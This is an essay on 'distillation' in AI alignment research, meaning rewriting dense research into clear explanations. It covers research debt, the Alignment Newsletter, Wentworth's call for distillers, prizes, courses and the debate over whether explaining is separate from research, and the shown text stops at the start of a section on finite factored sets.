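# The call for distillers: rewriting AI alignment research as clear explanations

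## Research debt and how alignment research was written up before 2022

In AI alignment research, distillation means rewriting research so that other people can understand it with less effort. A distiller is someone whose main work is writing such explanations. The word spread through the field after the alignment researcher John Wentworth published "Call For Distillers" in April 2022, but the idea is older and came from machine learning and mathematics. Machine learning also has an unrelated technique called distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one.

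*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the aim of alignment research as building AI systems that "behave in line with human intentions and values". The research directions it covers share this goal but have no common method. Someone who trains language models on human ratings and someone who proves theorems about idealised agents may both work on alignment, yet each may have trouble following the other's notation.

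Much of this work never appeared as a journal article or conference paper. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an attempt to gather the field's output and sort it by computer, collected 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a public site where alignment researchers publish. The theoretical work was mostly on the Forum. More work appeared on LessWrong, a community site about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources. Posting lets researchers share an idea within days. According to the same study, this emphasis on speed has made the research landscape opaque to young researchers trying to enter it.

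This problem is worst in new mathematics. No referee makes a forum writer define symbols or give examples, and a post late in a series may depend on definitions from several earlier ones. Students of an established branch of mathematics can turn to a textbook or a lecturer, but when two people have just invented a theory on a forum, their posts are often the only source. Those posts have to explain the theory to readers who have no teacher to ask, even if the writers mainly meant to record a result.

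### Olah and Carter's essay

*Research Debt*, by Chris Olah and Shan Carter (2017), is the standard account of the problem. It compares learning a field to climbing a mountain. Everyone who reaches the top adds a few stones, so the next person has further to climb. Olah and Carter regard most of the climb as a debt left by earlier researchers, though researchers tend to treat it as a rite of passage. The analogy is with technical debt, the programmer's term for hastily written code that is harder to maintain later.

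Olah and Carter describe several forms of research debt. Some ideas have only bad explanations, and others remain as rough as when someone first had them. Poor notation and abstractions survive because they came first. There is also noise, because so many papers compete for attention that nobody can filter them. Research debt therefore covers digesting ideas as well as explaining them. Olah and Carter think the two largely go together, since a person who can't explain an idea well often doesn't understand it as well as they could.

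The debt builds up through missing interpretive labour, the effort needed to get an idea across. The person explaining and the people trying to understand divide this effort between them. A careful author can take on most of it, and a careless one can leave nearly all of it to the audience. With one listener the split hardly matters to the total. With many readers it matters a great deal, because the author pays once and every reader pays again:

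total effort = a + bN

Here a is the effort spent explaining, b is the effort each reader spends understanding, and N is the number of readers. Raising a to lower b becomes more worthwhile as N grows.

If each of N researchers in a field spends *a* hours writing up their own work and *b* hours understanding each colleague's, each spends *a* + *b*(N − 1) hours in total, and the field spends *a*N + *b*N(N − 1). The time spent explaining grows in proportion to the size of the field, and the time spent understanding grows with its square. In an invented example, each researcher has 400 hours a year for both tasks, and a write-up takes 40 hours to produce and 4 hours to understand. The field can then hold 91 people before somebody has to stop reading a colleague's work. If a write-up takes 60 hours to produce and 2 to understand, the limit rises to 171. Beyond the limit, Olah and Carter expect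 people to specialise and the field to fragment.

In Olah and Carter's experience, most good researchers leave their work in rough form because they don't find it worth diverting energy from new results. They doubt that the cynical explanation, that people like their work to look difficult, accounts for much. Plenty of people would like to do the explaining, they say, but have no career path, nowhere to learn the craft and few role models. The underlying problem is a lack of credit, because colleagues do not regard a good explanation as a research contribution.

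Olah and Carter also warn that leaving the explaining to people who cannot yet do research will fail, because refining an idea takes "creativity and deep understanding, just as much as novel research". Good explanations often change the idea, through a better abstraction or a new notation, and someone who half understands the original cannot make that change safely. They also argue that a single textbook author cannot clear a field's research debt, since nobody has the energy to polish every idea from scratch. They offer no data for these claims, which should be weighed as the judgement of two people with long experience of explaining machine learning.

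Expertise isn't enough either. In August 2021 Olah discussed the subject again in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He described a pattern he found mysterious, in which a knowledgeable author writes something hard to follow, hears complaints, and makes it worse by revising it. Olah's hypothesis is that the author has already memorised the terms and cares about the answer, while the reader has to hold each new term in working memory and has no reason yet to push through the hard parts. So the author responds to complaints by adding detail, which overloads the reader further.

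### When a better explanation pays for itself

Under this model, extra work on an explanation saves time overall if the number of readers exceeds the extra hours spent writing divided by the hours saved per reader. For example, if an author spends 20 extra hours and saves each reader half an hour, the work breaks even at 40 readers. With 200 readers, it saves them 100 hours. With 15, it saves only 7.5, so leaving the text alone would have taken less time in total.

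Olah and Carter illustrate the multiplier with Olah's blog, where an average post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours in total. Alignment research had a much smaller audience. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, guessed that if most technical safety researchers and most strategy and policy researchers subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 subscribers. Any one theory within the field would have a fraction of those readers, so the argument from reading time is weaker for the specialised topics that tend to have the worst explanations.

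It can still hold with few readers, though. If the original is so hard that a good rewrite saves each reader ten hours, two readers together save the 20 hours spent writing it. Olah also pointed out in the 2021 interview that a better explanation attracts people who would otherwise not have tried, and that one that becomes better than all the others can become the default reference and gain readers very suddenly. His most-read piece, a tutorial on a type of neural network called an LSTM, had been read several million times. If a reader abandons a paper after an hour, the formula counts only that hour and leaves out whatever they would have done with the idea.

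### Early attempts: a newsletter, summaries and a journal

Shah's Alignment Newsletter is the best-documented early attempt to do this kind of work for alignment. It began on 9 April 2018 as a weekly email summarising new papers and posts, with Shah's opinion of each, and a public spreadsheet collected the summaries. After a year it had 889 subscribers, and just over half of them opened a typical issue. Each issue took 15 to 20 hours of work in all, so it saved more time than it took if each person who opened it saved more than two or three minutes. Counting only the time saved by 100 researchers raises that threshold to 9 to 12 minutes each, which is still a small saving to expect from a digest that spares people from reading whole papers.

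Yet Shah was unsure that the newsletter was worth writing. Shah received comments on its content about once every three or four weeks. Shah thought its main benefit was helping researchers follow work outside their own subfield, but admitted that it might not be doing this at all. It is much easier to count the hours spent on an explanation than to find out whether anyone does better research afterwards. Two years later, Shah was no more certain that the newsletter was worthwhile.

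The newsletter also paid people to summarise research. In September 2019, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* announced eight active summarisers, a formal application process and optional pay for everyone involved. The *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, which Shah published in April 2021, reported 2,443 subscribers, but more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries and Shah was again producing most of the content. Shah still considered the recruitment a success because the newcomers had been easier to train than expected and most had written a fair number of good summaries before stopping. Shah's own summaries had moved from what the retrospective calls "advertisements", which tell readers whether a paper is worth their time, towards "explanations", which give the key insight so that readers don't need the paper. Explanations are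 much closer to distillation and take more space. Each issue also covered fewer articles, because Shah had formed firmer views about what alignment researchers needed to know and chose papers accordingly.

Effective altruists were having a similar discussion about their own ideas. In March 2020 Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2020), complained in *Suggestion* that many useful concepts existed only in conversation or scattered fragments, so people reinvented them or gave them several names. Aird referred readers to the idea of research debt and asked them to summarize whatever they were already learning or, if that was too much work, to post collections of quotations, definitions and sources. Aird had a more relaxed view of who can help than Olah and Carter, but the two views are compatible if the tasks are kept separate, since gathering the main points of a literature in one place is easier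 than finding a better way to think about it. Aird was writing about effective altruism in general and Olah's 2021 interview concerned research in general, so neither was an appeal about alignment in particular.

Olah had by then spent years on Distill, a volunteer-run online machine learning journal that published interactive articles and visual explanations. Its founders reasoned that researchers neglected such work because it earned no academic credit, and that a proper journal could provide that credit. On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus, which they said they might extend indefinitely. In the notice, *Distill Hiatus* (2021), they wrote that they no longer believed this theory. In their view, open-minded institutions already took good explanations seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones were not swayed by a journal like Distill. They now thought the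 main bottleneck was the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required. The volunteer editors had often spent 50 hours or more on an early article, and several burned out.

That is a substantial revision of the 2017 essay, partly by the same person. Olah said in the 80,000 Hours interview that even if an institution treats a tutorial like an ordinary paper, the tutorial may take five times as much effort, and few people will put in that effort for the sake of their careers. Those who do the work are mostly people who feel they have to. Distill is good evidence of this because its editors tried the obvious remedy for several years and had good reason to want it to succeed. It is weaker evidence about plain written explanations, which need no web developer. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) reports that, as of April 2025, the journal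 was still on hiatus and had no successor.

People were still reading the essay in March 2022, when a post on the EA Forum excerpted it and recommended it to a wider audience. The post noted that new mathematics helps AI alignment only if the people who would build on it understand it.

### The infra-Bayesianism job offer

In the same month, Abram Demski advertised in *Job Offering* for someone to help an alignment project communicate infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework that Demski considered very promising for alignment. On 24 March 2022, Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared the advertisement on a chat server for category theorists and remarked that only a small number of people could follow frameworks of this kind at the time.

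Infra-Bayesianism addresses a weakness in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses, and the usual guarantees of good performance hold only if one of them is true. This is a bad assumption for an agent inside the world it is reasoning about because, as Vanessa Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), such an agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis be, roughly, a set of probability distributions, so the truth only has to lie somewhere inside one of the sets. The agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. For example, if an agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, it will decline a 45-cent ticket that pays a dollar on heads, because in the worst case the ticket is worth 40 cents. But if the agent updates each distribution in a set separately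 as evidence arrives, it can end up with a different plan from the one it would have chosen by considering every contingency beforehand. Avoiding this requires a more general object than a set of distributions, and the mathematics becomes difficult.

Demski reported that several people had "bounced off" the existing posts, and suspected that nearly everyone had. Demski had worked carefully through the first three more than once and still could not apply the ideas with confidence. In the comments, one reader described giving up after four posts, then returning to them and guessing what an "inframeasure" was, but suspecting the guess was wrong. The same reader had first thought the series was reporting established mathematics, and only later realised that it was original research being explained for the first time. Another commenter recalled that the podcast interview was probably the first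 thing on the subject they had not bounced off. Unlike a reader, an interviewer can stop the speaker to ask what a term means.

The advertisement's requirements were close to Olah and Carter's warning. Applicants had to be able to fully understand the mathematics, which drew on topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, and they also needed good judgement about exposition and skill as editors. The likely duties included re-explaining the theory from the ground up and helping with a textbook and exercises. Some commenters thought this was too much to ask of one person. One proposed a wiki, so that people could contribute without first mastering the whole theory. Another suggested bounties for smaller pieces, guessing that a few tasks of 100 hours each might cost $50,000 to $100,000. Someone later asked whether the offer had led to a hire who went on to produce anything,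 and the reply was "yes", with no details.

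## The case for specialist distillers and the case against a separate role

John Wentworth published *Call For Distillers* on LessWrong on 4 April 2022, within weeks of the infra-Bayesianism advertisement. He argued that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at explaining their work, and that even those who explain well are slow, because a decent explanation takes a lot of effort and delays the next result. His example was his own recent post on a result about abstraction, which came out about two months after he had the rough mathematics because explaining it was so much work. He still didn't think much of the explanation, and he had not yet written anything that made clear why the result was interesting.

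Wentworth thought that working out the intuitive meaning of someone else's mathematics, seeing why it matters and explaining it to others was a separate skill. He proposed that people who have this skill use it on behalf of researchers who don't. The distiller would do most of the work, so that researchers spend little effort briefing the distiller and readers spend little effort understanding the result. In Olah and Carter's model, the distiller takes over most of the effort of explaining and also reduces the effort required of each reader.

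### Independent and adjunct distillers

Wentworth sketched two versions of the job. One is the independent distiller, who works alone on other people's published research, explains what the work is for, comes up with new examples, finds the key intuitive story behind an argument and shows how that story fits the intended applications. Wentworth expected the examples and the story to be the hard part, and thought few people would be good at them. He named Rob Miles as an existing example. Miles makes YouTube videos about technical results and arguments in alignment, though for a somewhat more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind.

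An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking about and why. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see work in progress. An adjunct may also speed up the research by providing good examples while the ideas are still forming. The role requires writing quickly and often, without too much perfectionism, but Wentworth thought the main obstacle was finding someone to work with. His example of an adjunct was Mark Xu, who had written up some of the thinking of the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. A commenter pointed out that the infra-Bayesianism vacancy was also an adjunct role, though it wasn't called one.

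Wentworth was calling for an occupation that hardly existed in alignment, and neither Miles nor Xu quite fits it. Miles makes videos for a wider public, and Wentworth believed that Xu had taken up distilling while planning to do technical research later. Wentworth called that a good strategy and expected it to be common, though he thought people who stayed in distillation would get better at it.

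He advised would-be independent distillers to choose some research, distil it, and show the results to a grant-maker such as the Long-Term Future Fund, though he warned that their first attempts might not be very good. Would-be adjuncts should just ask researchers, which he thought people do too rarely, and explain what the researchers would gain. Someone who wanted to prove themselves first could distil a researcher's public work, or interview the researcher about one piece of it and write that up.

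One commenter said they didn't understand how anyone could produce useful mathematics without already having examples and an intuitive story in mind. If researchers have that story but leave it out, an adjunct can ask them for it, while an independent distiller has to reconstruct it from the symbols, which is much harder and may produce a different story.

### Shorter, longer and newer

Julian Hazell (2022) extended Wentworth's idea to effective altruism in *Another call for EA distillers*. Hazell complained that new posts and papers appeared faster than anyone could absorb them. The proposed distiller would publish timely summaries of the most important ideas, perhaps with recordings or videos. Most organisations in effective altruism were too small to employ an adjunct distiller, so Hazell preferred an independent person, or a new organisation, covering many subjects. Hazell expected the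 summaries to help outsiders, but thought they might help people already in the movement more, by saving them time. Within weeks, the research organisation Rethink Priorities was supporting a similar project, the *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary* (2022). The summary for 21 to 27 August covered posts with more than 40 karma, a score based on readers' votes.

Hazell's distiller mainly shortens the material, while Wentworth's may well lengthen it. Several LessWrong readers disliked the word "distillation" because distilling a liquid concentrates it, whereas a good explanation of a dense proof adds examples, pictures and repetition. One of them preferred "pedagogy" and another thought "dilution" was more accurate, while a defender of the term replied that a distiller does remove jargon.

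Wentworth thought that a growing number of distillations just repeated the original or cut it down, and that a distillation should often be longer than its source, according to *Subdivisions for Useful Distillations?*. The post was written by a newcomer who had attended his workshops at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. It proposed calling the long kind of distillation "expansive" and the short kind "contractive".

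Jonas Hallgren went further than either of them, describing distillation as a way to speed up research directly. In Hallgren's model, a researcher who is stuck looks for a similar problem that someone has already solved and tries to adapt the method. Progress then depends on how quickly the researcher can find and try out other people's perspectives. In Hallgren's made-up example, an infra-Bayesian theorist borrows from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. That work offers seven perspectives, only one of which helps. A distiller can shorten the search by summarising the seven or clarifying what each is good for. A distiller can also re-examine the old work and come up with an eighth, usually as a list of new open questions.

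The mechanism is plausible, but Hallgren gave no example of it happening and expressed little confidence in the curve showing how much faster research would go. The eighth perspective also stretches the definition of distillation. When a reader of the curriculum for a later course objected that "distillation" had seemed to mean presenting one existing work more clearly, the reply was that it could cover any reinterpretation of existing research, which would include a good deal of ordinary research.

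### Whether explaining is separate from research

A commenter on *Call For Distillers* made a related objection, that research and distillation overlap. Researchers also read things, get confused and work their way out of the confusion, but often don't write down how they did it. Someone preparing to teach an idea may discover that the original is wrong, which is itself original research. The commenter wanted active researchers to consider pausing to explain things better, even at the expense of new results, whereas Wentworth wanted to relieve them of that work.

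Another commenter thought the idea of a separate role came from treating alignment as mathematics. A theorem can be finished but badly written, so a distiller can rewrite it. Much conceptual work on alignment is closer to a long argument in which people make assumptions, object, reply and retract across posts, papers and talks. Anyone who explains such an argument has to decide which objections succeeded, and so takes part in it. This seems right about conceptual work, but infra-Bayesianism is a body of definitions and theorems, and people were failing to read it for much more ordinary reasons.

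A mathematician in the same discussion worried about what happens to a field that stops expecting authors to explain their work. They worked in both arithmetic geometry, where authors are expected to explain a lot, and enumerative geometry, where poor and incomplete explanations are standard. The looser standard sometimes lets enumerative geometers move faster, but it also leaves gaps in the foundations that cause a lot of trouble later, and it hides critical points in unwritten details. The commenter granted that their complaint was really about rigour, which in their experience is often missing when explanation is, and that many colleagues who recognise the difference don't think it is a bad thing. Even so, Wentworth's plan carries a similar risk, because authors who rely on someone else to tidy up may skip the step in which they would have noticed their own mistakes.

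It is also unclear who would take the job. A commenter on Hazell's post, using the name grant, argued that distilling and research need very similar skills, so most people who could distil well will become researchers instead, for the status and the impact. Hazell replied that the two abilities probably go together but not perfectly, since many excellent academics struggle to simplify their ideas for a general audience. A third participant added that distillers can work from anywhere, while researchers often need to live near a research group. Hazell's own example of good distillation supports grant's argument, since Shah wrote the Alignment Newsletter as a PhD student and later became a research scientist at DeepMind.

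One supporter of the role suggested that plenty of people who want to be alignment researchers won't be good enough, and that many of them might do more good as distillers. Olah and Carter would not have recruited distillers from that group, given their warning about people who cannot yet do research. Yet *Research Debt* also puts the distiller alongside the theoretician, the experimentalist and the research engineer, so it is possible to favour specialist distillers and still deny that their work is separate from research. A field that accepts this has to find its distillers among people who could have been researchers, and grant argues that those people have better offers.

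Wentworth did not draw a firm line between distillation and original research. Commenting on the newcomer's post about kinds of distillation, he said he considered *Risks from Learned Optimization* a distillation, and one of the most valuable in alignment to date. The 2019 paper, by Hubinger and colleagues, describes what can go wrong when training produces a model that pursues goals of its own, and alignment researchers usually treat it as original work. Wentworth counted it as a distillation because many people in the field already used the ideas before the paper set them out. This surprised the newcomer, who had found the paper very hard to follow on a first reading and had just written a distillation of its opening part. The paper had made the ideas clearer for people who already partly knew them, but beginners still needed someone to explain it to them.

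### How much time a distiller saves

Wentworth soon tried out the division of labour. On 25 April 2022, he posted *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*, a short mathematical argument without the usual examples, motivation and context, and asked someone else to write a readable version. A reader, Jacob, offered $500 for a good one. Another reader, Thomas, took up the offer and wrote *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto-Efficient Decisions*.

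The argument concerns an agent that doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in. Its choice is Pareto-efficient if no other choice would do at least as well in every world and better in at least one. A standard result in economics, which requires the set of achievable outcomes to be convex, then says that there are weights P[X], one for each world X and adding up to 1, such that the agent's choice of action A maximises

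Σ P[X] · u(A, X)

Here u(A, X) is how well action A turns out in world X. If we read the weights as probabilities, the sum is the agent's expected utility.

Now suppose the agent sees some partial information, f(X), before it acts, and needs a rule for what to do after each possible observation o. Its choice for o makes no difference in worlds where it would have seen something else. It can therefore ignore those worlds and maximise only the terms for which f(X) = o. Those terms add up to

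P[f(X) = o] · E[u(A, X) | f(X) = o]

The first factor is the probability of seeing o, which is the same whatever the agent does next. So maximising the whole expression means maximising the second factor, the expected utility given o. The agent behaves as if it had updated its beliefs on the evidence, although nobody assumed it knew any probability theory.

Thomas explained this with a poker player who is deciding what to do if the opponent raises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opponent raises as a bluff with probability 0.3 and on a strong hand with probability 0.1. Calling wins 10 chips against a bluff and loses 20 against a strong hand, while folding yields 0. Weighting the payoffs of calling by these probabilities gives 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 1, which is more than 0, so the player should call. Dividing by 0.4, the probability of a raise, gives an expected gain of 2.5 chips once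 the opponent has raised. This doesn't change the decision, and neither calculation uses the payoffs in worlds without a raise.

Thomas could not see why Wentworth's post needed several decisions, each based on different information, rather than just one. Wentworth's first answer didn't settle it, so he tried again. With a single decision, the agent can always be described as caring only about what it observes, so the description doesn't need an underlying world. With many decisions based on different observations, one underlying world can be a simpler description than all the observations together. Some combinations of behaviour also fit no goal about the world, though Wentworth had not yet found an example to prove this. Thomas proposed one, later corrected its numbers, and turned the exchange into a new section of the distillation. In his example, a diner picks the highest-rated restaurants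 on one review site and the lowest-rated on another. With enough choices like that, no preference about the restaurants themselves could explain them all.

All this supports the view that explanation and research overlap. The distiller's questions led to a better account of why the result mattered, and a reader preparing to attempt the distillation noticed that some probabilities were missing from the sums. The omission was only a typo and didn't change the main theorem.

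The time saving was less impressive. Thomas spent about three days on the piece, including two to three hours understanding the mathematics. Drafts and conversations took about two hours of Wentworth's time. Wentworth had estimated he would need about a full day to write the explanation himself, or three to four hours if the idea was already on his mind and he felt like writing. With eight-hour days, the arrangement saved him about six hours on the first estimate and one or two on the second, and took about 24 hours of Thomas's time. Each hour Wentworth saved therefore took Thomas roughly four to 24 hours. These figures exclude any time Wentworth spent writing the bare version and answering comments.

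This may be too harsh, because Wentworth said that an idea like this would normally sit in his notebook until a conversation gave him a reason to write it up. Without Thomas there might have been no readable version for a long time. Thomas also thought it was a poor choice of material, because Wentworth already writes well compared with most alignment researchers. Thomas saw more value in distilling famously opaque writing, such as Christiano's, or in talking to researchers about things they are too busy to write down. Thomas was also unhappy with the result, which seemed too wordy for a fairly obvious point.

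One piece by one writer cannot establish how many hours of a distiller's time typically replace an hour of a researcher's, but it shows that handing over the explaining can take more time than it saves, in which case the benefit has to come from what readers gain. It also gives some support to Wentworth's view of the skill, since the writer spent only about a tenth of the time understanding the mathematics and nearly all the rest finding a way to explain it. Judging the distillation also took work, as Jacob spent two hours reading both posts without reaching a verdict and offered to pay if someone trustworthy vouched for it.

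### Whether the work is undervalued

The claim that explaining research is undervalued needs separate evidence, because useful work may already get the credit it deserves. Later in 2022, a post on the EA Forum argued that effective altruism had too few summaries because writers earned neither money nor prestige for them. The post estimated the cost to the movement at between $160,000 and $140 million, with a median of $6.5 million, and suggested that about $20,000 in prizes would greatly improve matters. The top of the estimated range is 875 times the bottom. The calculation multiplies guesses about how much people read, how much of a work's value survives in a summary, and the value of an hour of a reader's time, which ranged from $10 to $1,000. One commenter asked where the model accounted for whether the material was worth reading at all. This matters because readers can save time on material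 they don't need by skipping it, without a summary.

A commenter who wrote a newsletter said that writing summaries was a major reason for their own prestige and access to resources. The commenter thought summaries probably earned little karma because good ones are hard to write. The post's author asked whether the rewards came only in the long run. The commenter then shifted position somewhat, noting that people said they liked the newsletter but it didn't get much karma either. They also found that the original post's reasoning was circular, because it said readers gave summaries too little karma and then proposed using karma to judge which summaries were good. The author agreed that karma was a weaker measure than the post had implied.

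So votes may understate the value of this kind of work even when it improves a writer's reputation. The commenter who wanted researchers to explain more also suspected that good teaching material already impressed grant-makers. Wentworth later endorsed Issa Rice's criticism and accepted that his call had not addressed the main bottleneck to more good distillations.

A different commenter on *Call For Distillers* feared that distilling could damage a career. They had rewritten a chapter of the *Handbook of the Biology of Aging* in livelier language, crediting the original author with the ideas and structure, and then described the project on a Reddit forum for academics. Several respondents called it plagiarism and said that anyone considering it was unfit to be a graduate student. The commenter advised extreme care and suggested keeping distillations private, arguing that academics accept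 reviews and journalism but not a complete rewrite of one person's work.

Another reader replied that academics generally like it when people try to understand their work, and that a sentence at the top naming and linking to the source would be enough in almost every case. The Reddit episode is weak evidence against that, because the question first used the word "publish", which many respondents took to mean passing the chapter off as new work in a journal. The commenter did say, though, that most stayed hostile after a correction. The risk is probably real for someone who wants a career in a conventional academic department. It is smaller on a forum where the original author has asked for the rewrite, and Thomas's distillation opens with a line crediting Wentworth's post.

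## Whether prizes, courses and beginners produce good explanations

Asking for more distillations helps only if the people who respond can explain things well or can learn to. Wentworth expected distillers to improve with practice. Issa Rice was less hopeful, arguing in a LessWrong post of 25 May 2022 that almost nobody knows how to write good explanations, that those who sometimes manage it can't do so reliably or without great effort, and that the skill is hard to learn alone. If Rice is right, the field needs better knowledge of how to explain things as well as more volunteers.

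Rice wrote about exposition, meaning explanations that have to work without a teacher there to answer questions. When a commenter suggested borrowing from the theory of education, Rice replied that teaching is a much easier problem, because a tutor who sees that a student is lost can try something else. Teaching more people also requires more people who already understand the subject, and a new field is short of them.

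### Four strategies

Rice compared four ways of getting more good exposition. Encouragement makes sense if plenty of people could already do the work but haven't thought of it. Money makes sense if they could do it but can't take the time without being paid. Rice acknowledged that money can also work when few people are any good, provided that funders can identify them. Mentorship is better suited to a difficult skill, but a mentor can take only so many pupils and may be unable to put the skill into words. What the pupils learn also tends to stay within a small circle.

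Rice's preferred strategy was to treat exposition as a science by taking good explanations apart, finding out what makes them work and publishing the techniques. Rice compared explanation to mathematical proof. Bright high school students write terrible proofs, but a course or a few textbooks will reliably fix that. They also write terrible explanations, and no such course exists for those, though Rice thought someone could eventually create one. Until then, Rice wanted to keep the other three strategies in a supporting role. Rice worried that the distillation movement was relying only on encouragement and money.

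One commenter strongly agreed, saying that most of the distillations they had seen on LessWrong, including many of their own, had been useful exercises for the writer and "completely useless for most other people". Another described three ways to fail. A writer who doesn't understand the subject may produce something popular but misleading. A writer who doesn't understand beginners may produce something that experts admire but beginners can't follow. A writer who can't hold anyone's interest will produce a good but boring textbook.

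Wentworth endorsed the criticism, though he thought his call had been worth writing because it took little effort. He thought Rice had underrated one point in favour of money, that good explainers should be unusually easy for funders to identify because their work is public and people with less expertise can judge it. The main risk is that readers may only think they have understood, and Wentworth's remedy was to have them apply what they thought they had learned. He also found grounds for optimism in Rice's pessimism, since progress should be easy if feedback is easy to get and hardly anyone has studied the craft.

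That argument is reasonable, but someone has to run the test. Jacob, who had offered the $500 for a good version of Wentworth's own mathematics, couldn't tell just from reading whether Thomas had earned it. A LessWrong commenter had suggested borrowing a simple method from software design, in which you sit beside someone from the intended audience while they read, ask them to think aloud, and watch where they get stuck.

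In July, Rice (2022) explained the scientific approach further in *Exposition as science*, which suggested taking one genre and trying to produce the best example of it. Rice had tried this with a solutions manual for Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, and covered about a third of the exercises before moving on. Rice gave each exercise its own searchable web page with room for questions, included alternative proofs, added a section on how to think of the solution, and paid for an independent review. These improvements were easy to come up with, which suggested to Rice that few people had tried to make solutions manuals good.

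Rice also sorted mathematical examples into four kinds: obvious examples, surprising examples, obvious non-examples and surprising non-examples. For prime numbers, these might be 7, 2 (surprising because it is even), 12 and 91 (which looks prime but equals 7 × 13). In Rice's experience, most textbooks give mainly the obvious examples, so students have to work out for themselves exactly what a definition covers.

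Rice also made more ambitious proposals. Writers could explicitly track what the reader believes at each point, or invent a plausible story of how someone might have discovered an idea. They could also look for a new way of seeing the whole subject, as Sheldon Axler did in a linear algebra textbook that puts off determinants for as long as possible. Rice thought this mattered most, because a writer can get every small technique right and still leave the material needlessly hard, but wasn't sure whether finding a new view was a job for an explainer or a researcher. The proposals are sensible, but they rest on one person's experience and reading, and Rice didn't measure whether any of them helped readers.

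### The AI Safety Distillation Contest

Rice had in mind the AI Safety Distillation Contest, which EA Berkeley, an effective altruism group at the University of California, announced in April 2022. Wentworth's call had inspired the contest. Any university student could enter by 20 May, though the organiser mainly wanted undergraduates. Entrants chose a piece of alignment research, preferably from a recommended list, said which parts they would explain, and wrote a clearer version with a new example or application. They could also propose a solution to the problem the research addressed.

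The organiser's first two aims were to recruit computer science students who had never heard of alignment and to involve those already interested. The third was to produce useful distillations, which the organiser qualified with the word "potentially".

Five people who worked in alignment judged the contest, and each entry was scored by two of them. The rubric covered depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. Judges also gave an overall rating out of ten, independent of the rubric, and could add any number of points for an exceptional quality the other criteria missed.

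The organiser divided each score by that judge's average to adjust for harsh and generous judges, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. Nineteen entries scored above average with both judges. The organiser ranked their adjusted scores, added each entry's two ranks, and gave the top prizes to the entries with the lowest totals.

Dividing each score by the judge's average corrects for a judge who marks everyone low, but not for one whose scores are more spread out. Suppose two judges both average 40, and one gives a favourite entry 60 and the other gives theirs 48. The adjusted scores are 1.5 and 1.2, although both judges may have meant "the best I read". If the judges shared the work evenly, each also read only about 19 of the entries, so an entry in a strong batch was at a disadvantage. These flaws probably matter little for separating good entries from bad ones, but more for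 deciding who won $500 and who won $250.

The organiser counted 48 entries from 26 universities after removing duplicates and revisions. The 17 prizes totalled $9,000: $2,500 for first place, $1,250 for second, six of $500 and nine of $250. Adam Khoja of Berkeley won with an explanation of Wentworth's selection theorems, a research programme about which kinds of agent tend to emerge from processes such as evolution or neural network training. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with a geometrical account of universal adversarial perturbations, each a single small change that fools an image classifier when added to most pictures.

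The organiser estimated 60 to 80 hours of their own work and about 70 hours of other people's, including advertising, fundraising and judging. The total of 130 to 150 hours is roughly three hours for each entry. They justified the time mainly by the people the contest might bring into the field.

There is little evidence about how good the explanations were. Before the deadline, a commenter worried that an entry could read well but contain a subtle mistake that only a specialist would notice. Using judges from the field addressed that worry well, but specialists already know the material, so they are poor judges of whether an explanation would help a confused beginner. The organiser, who had not studied computer science, found the entries helpful and said a couple of other readers did too, but reported no test of whether anyone understood the original research better afterwards.

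### Public bounties and a six-week course

In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, offered up to ten bounties of $2,000 each for explainers that someone new to AI safety could understand. Entries had to draw on several sources and be broader than the Berkeley contest required. When a commenter suggested summarising the works the Center had listed as good examples, an organiser replied that they didn't just want "distillations" of single pieces. The scheme therefore paid for popular introductions and did little to help researchers understand each other's theorems.

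Another organiser commented that prizes had gone out during the competition and promised an account of the results in January. A reader later asked whether it had appeared, and got no answer. There seems to be no public account of what the prizes produced. The same announcement gave results for an earlier competition for short arguments about AI safety, in which 29 volunteers helped to reduce more than 800 submissions to about 80. The organisers didn't think they had enough data to rank those 80 accurately, and said that the best argument depends on the audience. This is some evidence against Wentworth's view that good explainers are easy to spot, though weeding out poor work is evidently easier than ranking what remains.

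The Distillation for Alignment Practicum came closest to Rice's idea of a science. Jonas Hallgren and Callum McDougall led it, and Wentworth had advised them to rebuild an early version from scratch. According to *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022), it would start in mid-September and last six weeks. It would have three to five groups, each with three or four participants and a facilitator, for a total of nine to 20 participants. Applicants needed to have finished an introductory course on AI safety or have equivalent knowledge.

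Participants spent the first week on what makes a distillation valuable and the second on how successful researchers write, after which they were supposed to have a hypothesis about what works. They practised understanding difficult material in the third week, wrote a distillation with feedback from the group over the next two, and reviewed their hypothesis in the final week. The organisers admitted that they weren't sure what makes a distillation great.

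An applicant thought two weeks of theory was too much, and would have preferred to write something short in the first week, get feedback and revise it. That seems right, because one finished piece per person is a weak test of any hypothesis about writing, especially if the only readers are three colleagues who watched it develop. The plan also did not include testing the pieces on outsiders. The organisers do not appear to have published any results, so it is unclear whether the participants improved.

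### A strong distillation and the usual kind

Wentworth also taught distillation at SERI MATS. His workshop there led to *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (Wache, 2022), one of the most admired distillations of the period. It explains finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for working out which of several variables comes first, in time or in a chain of causes.

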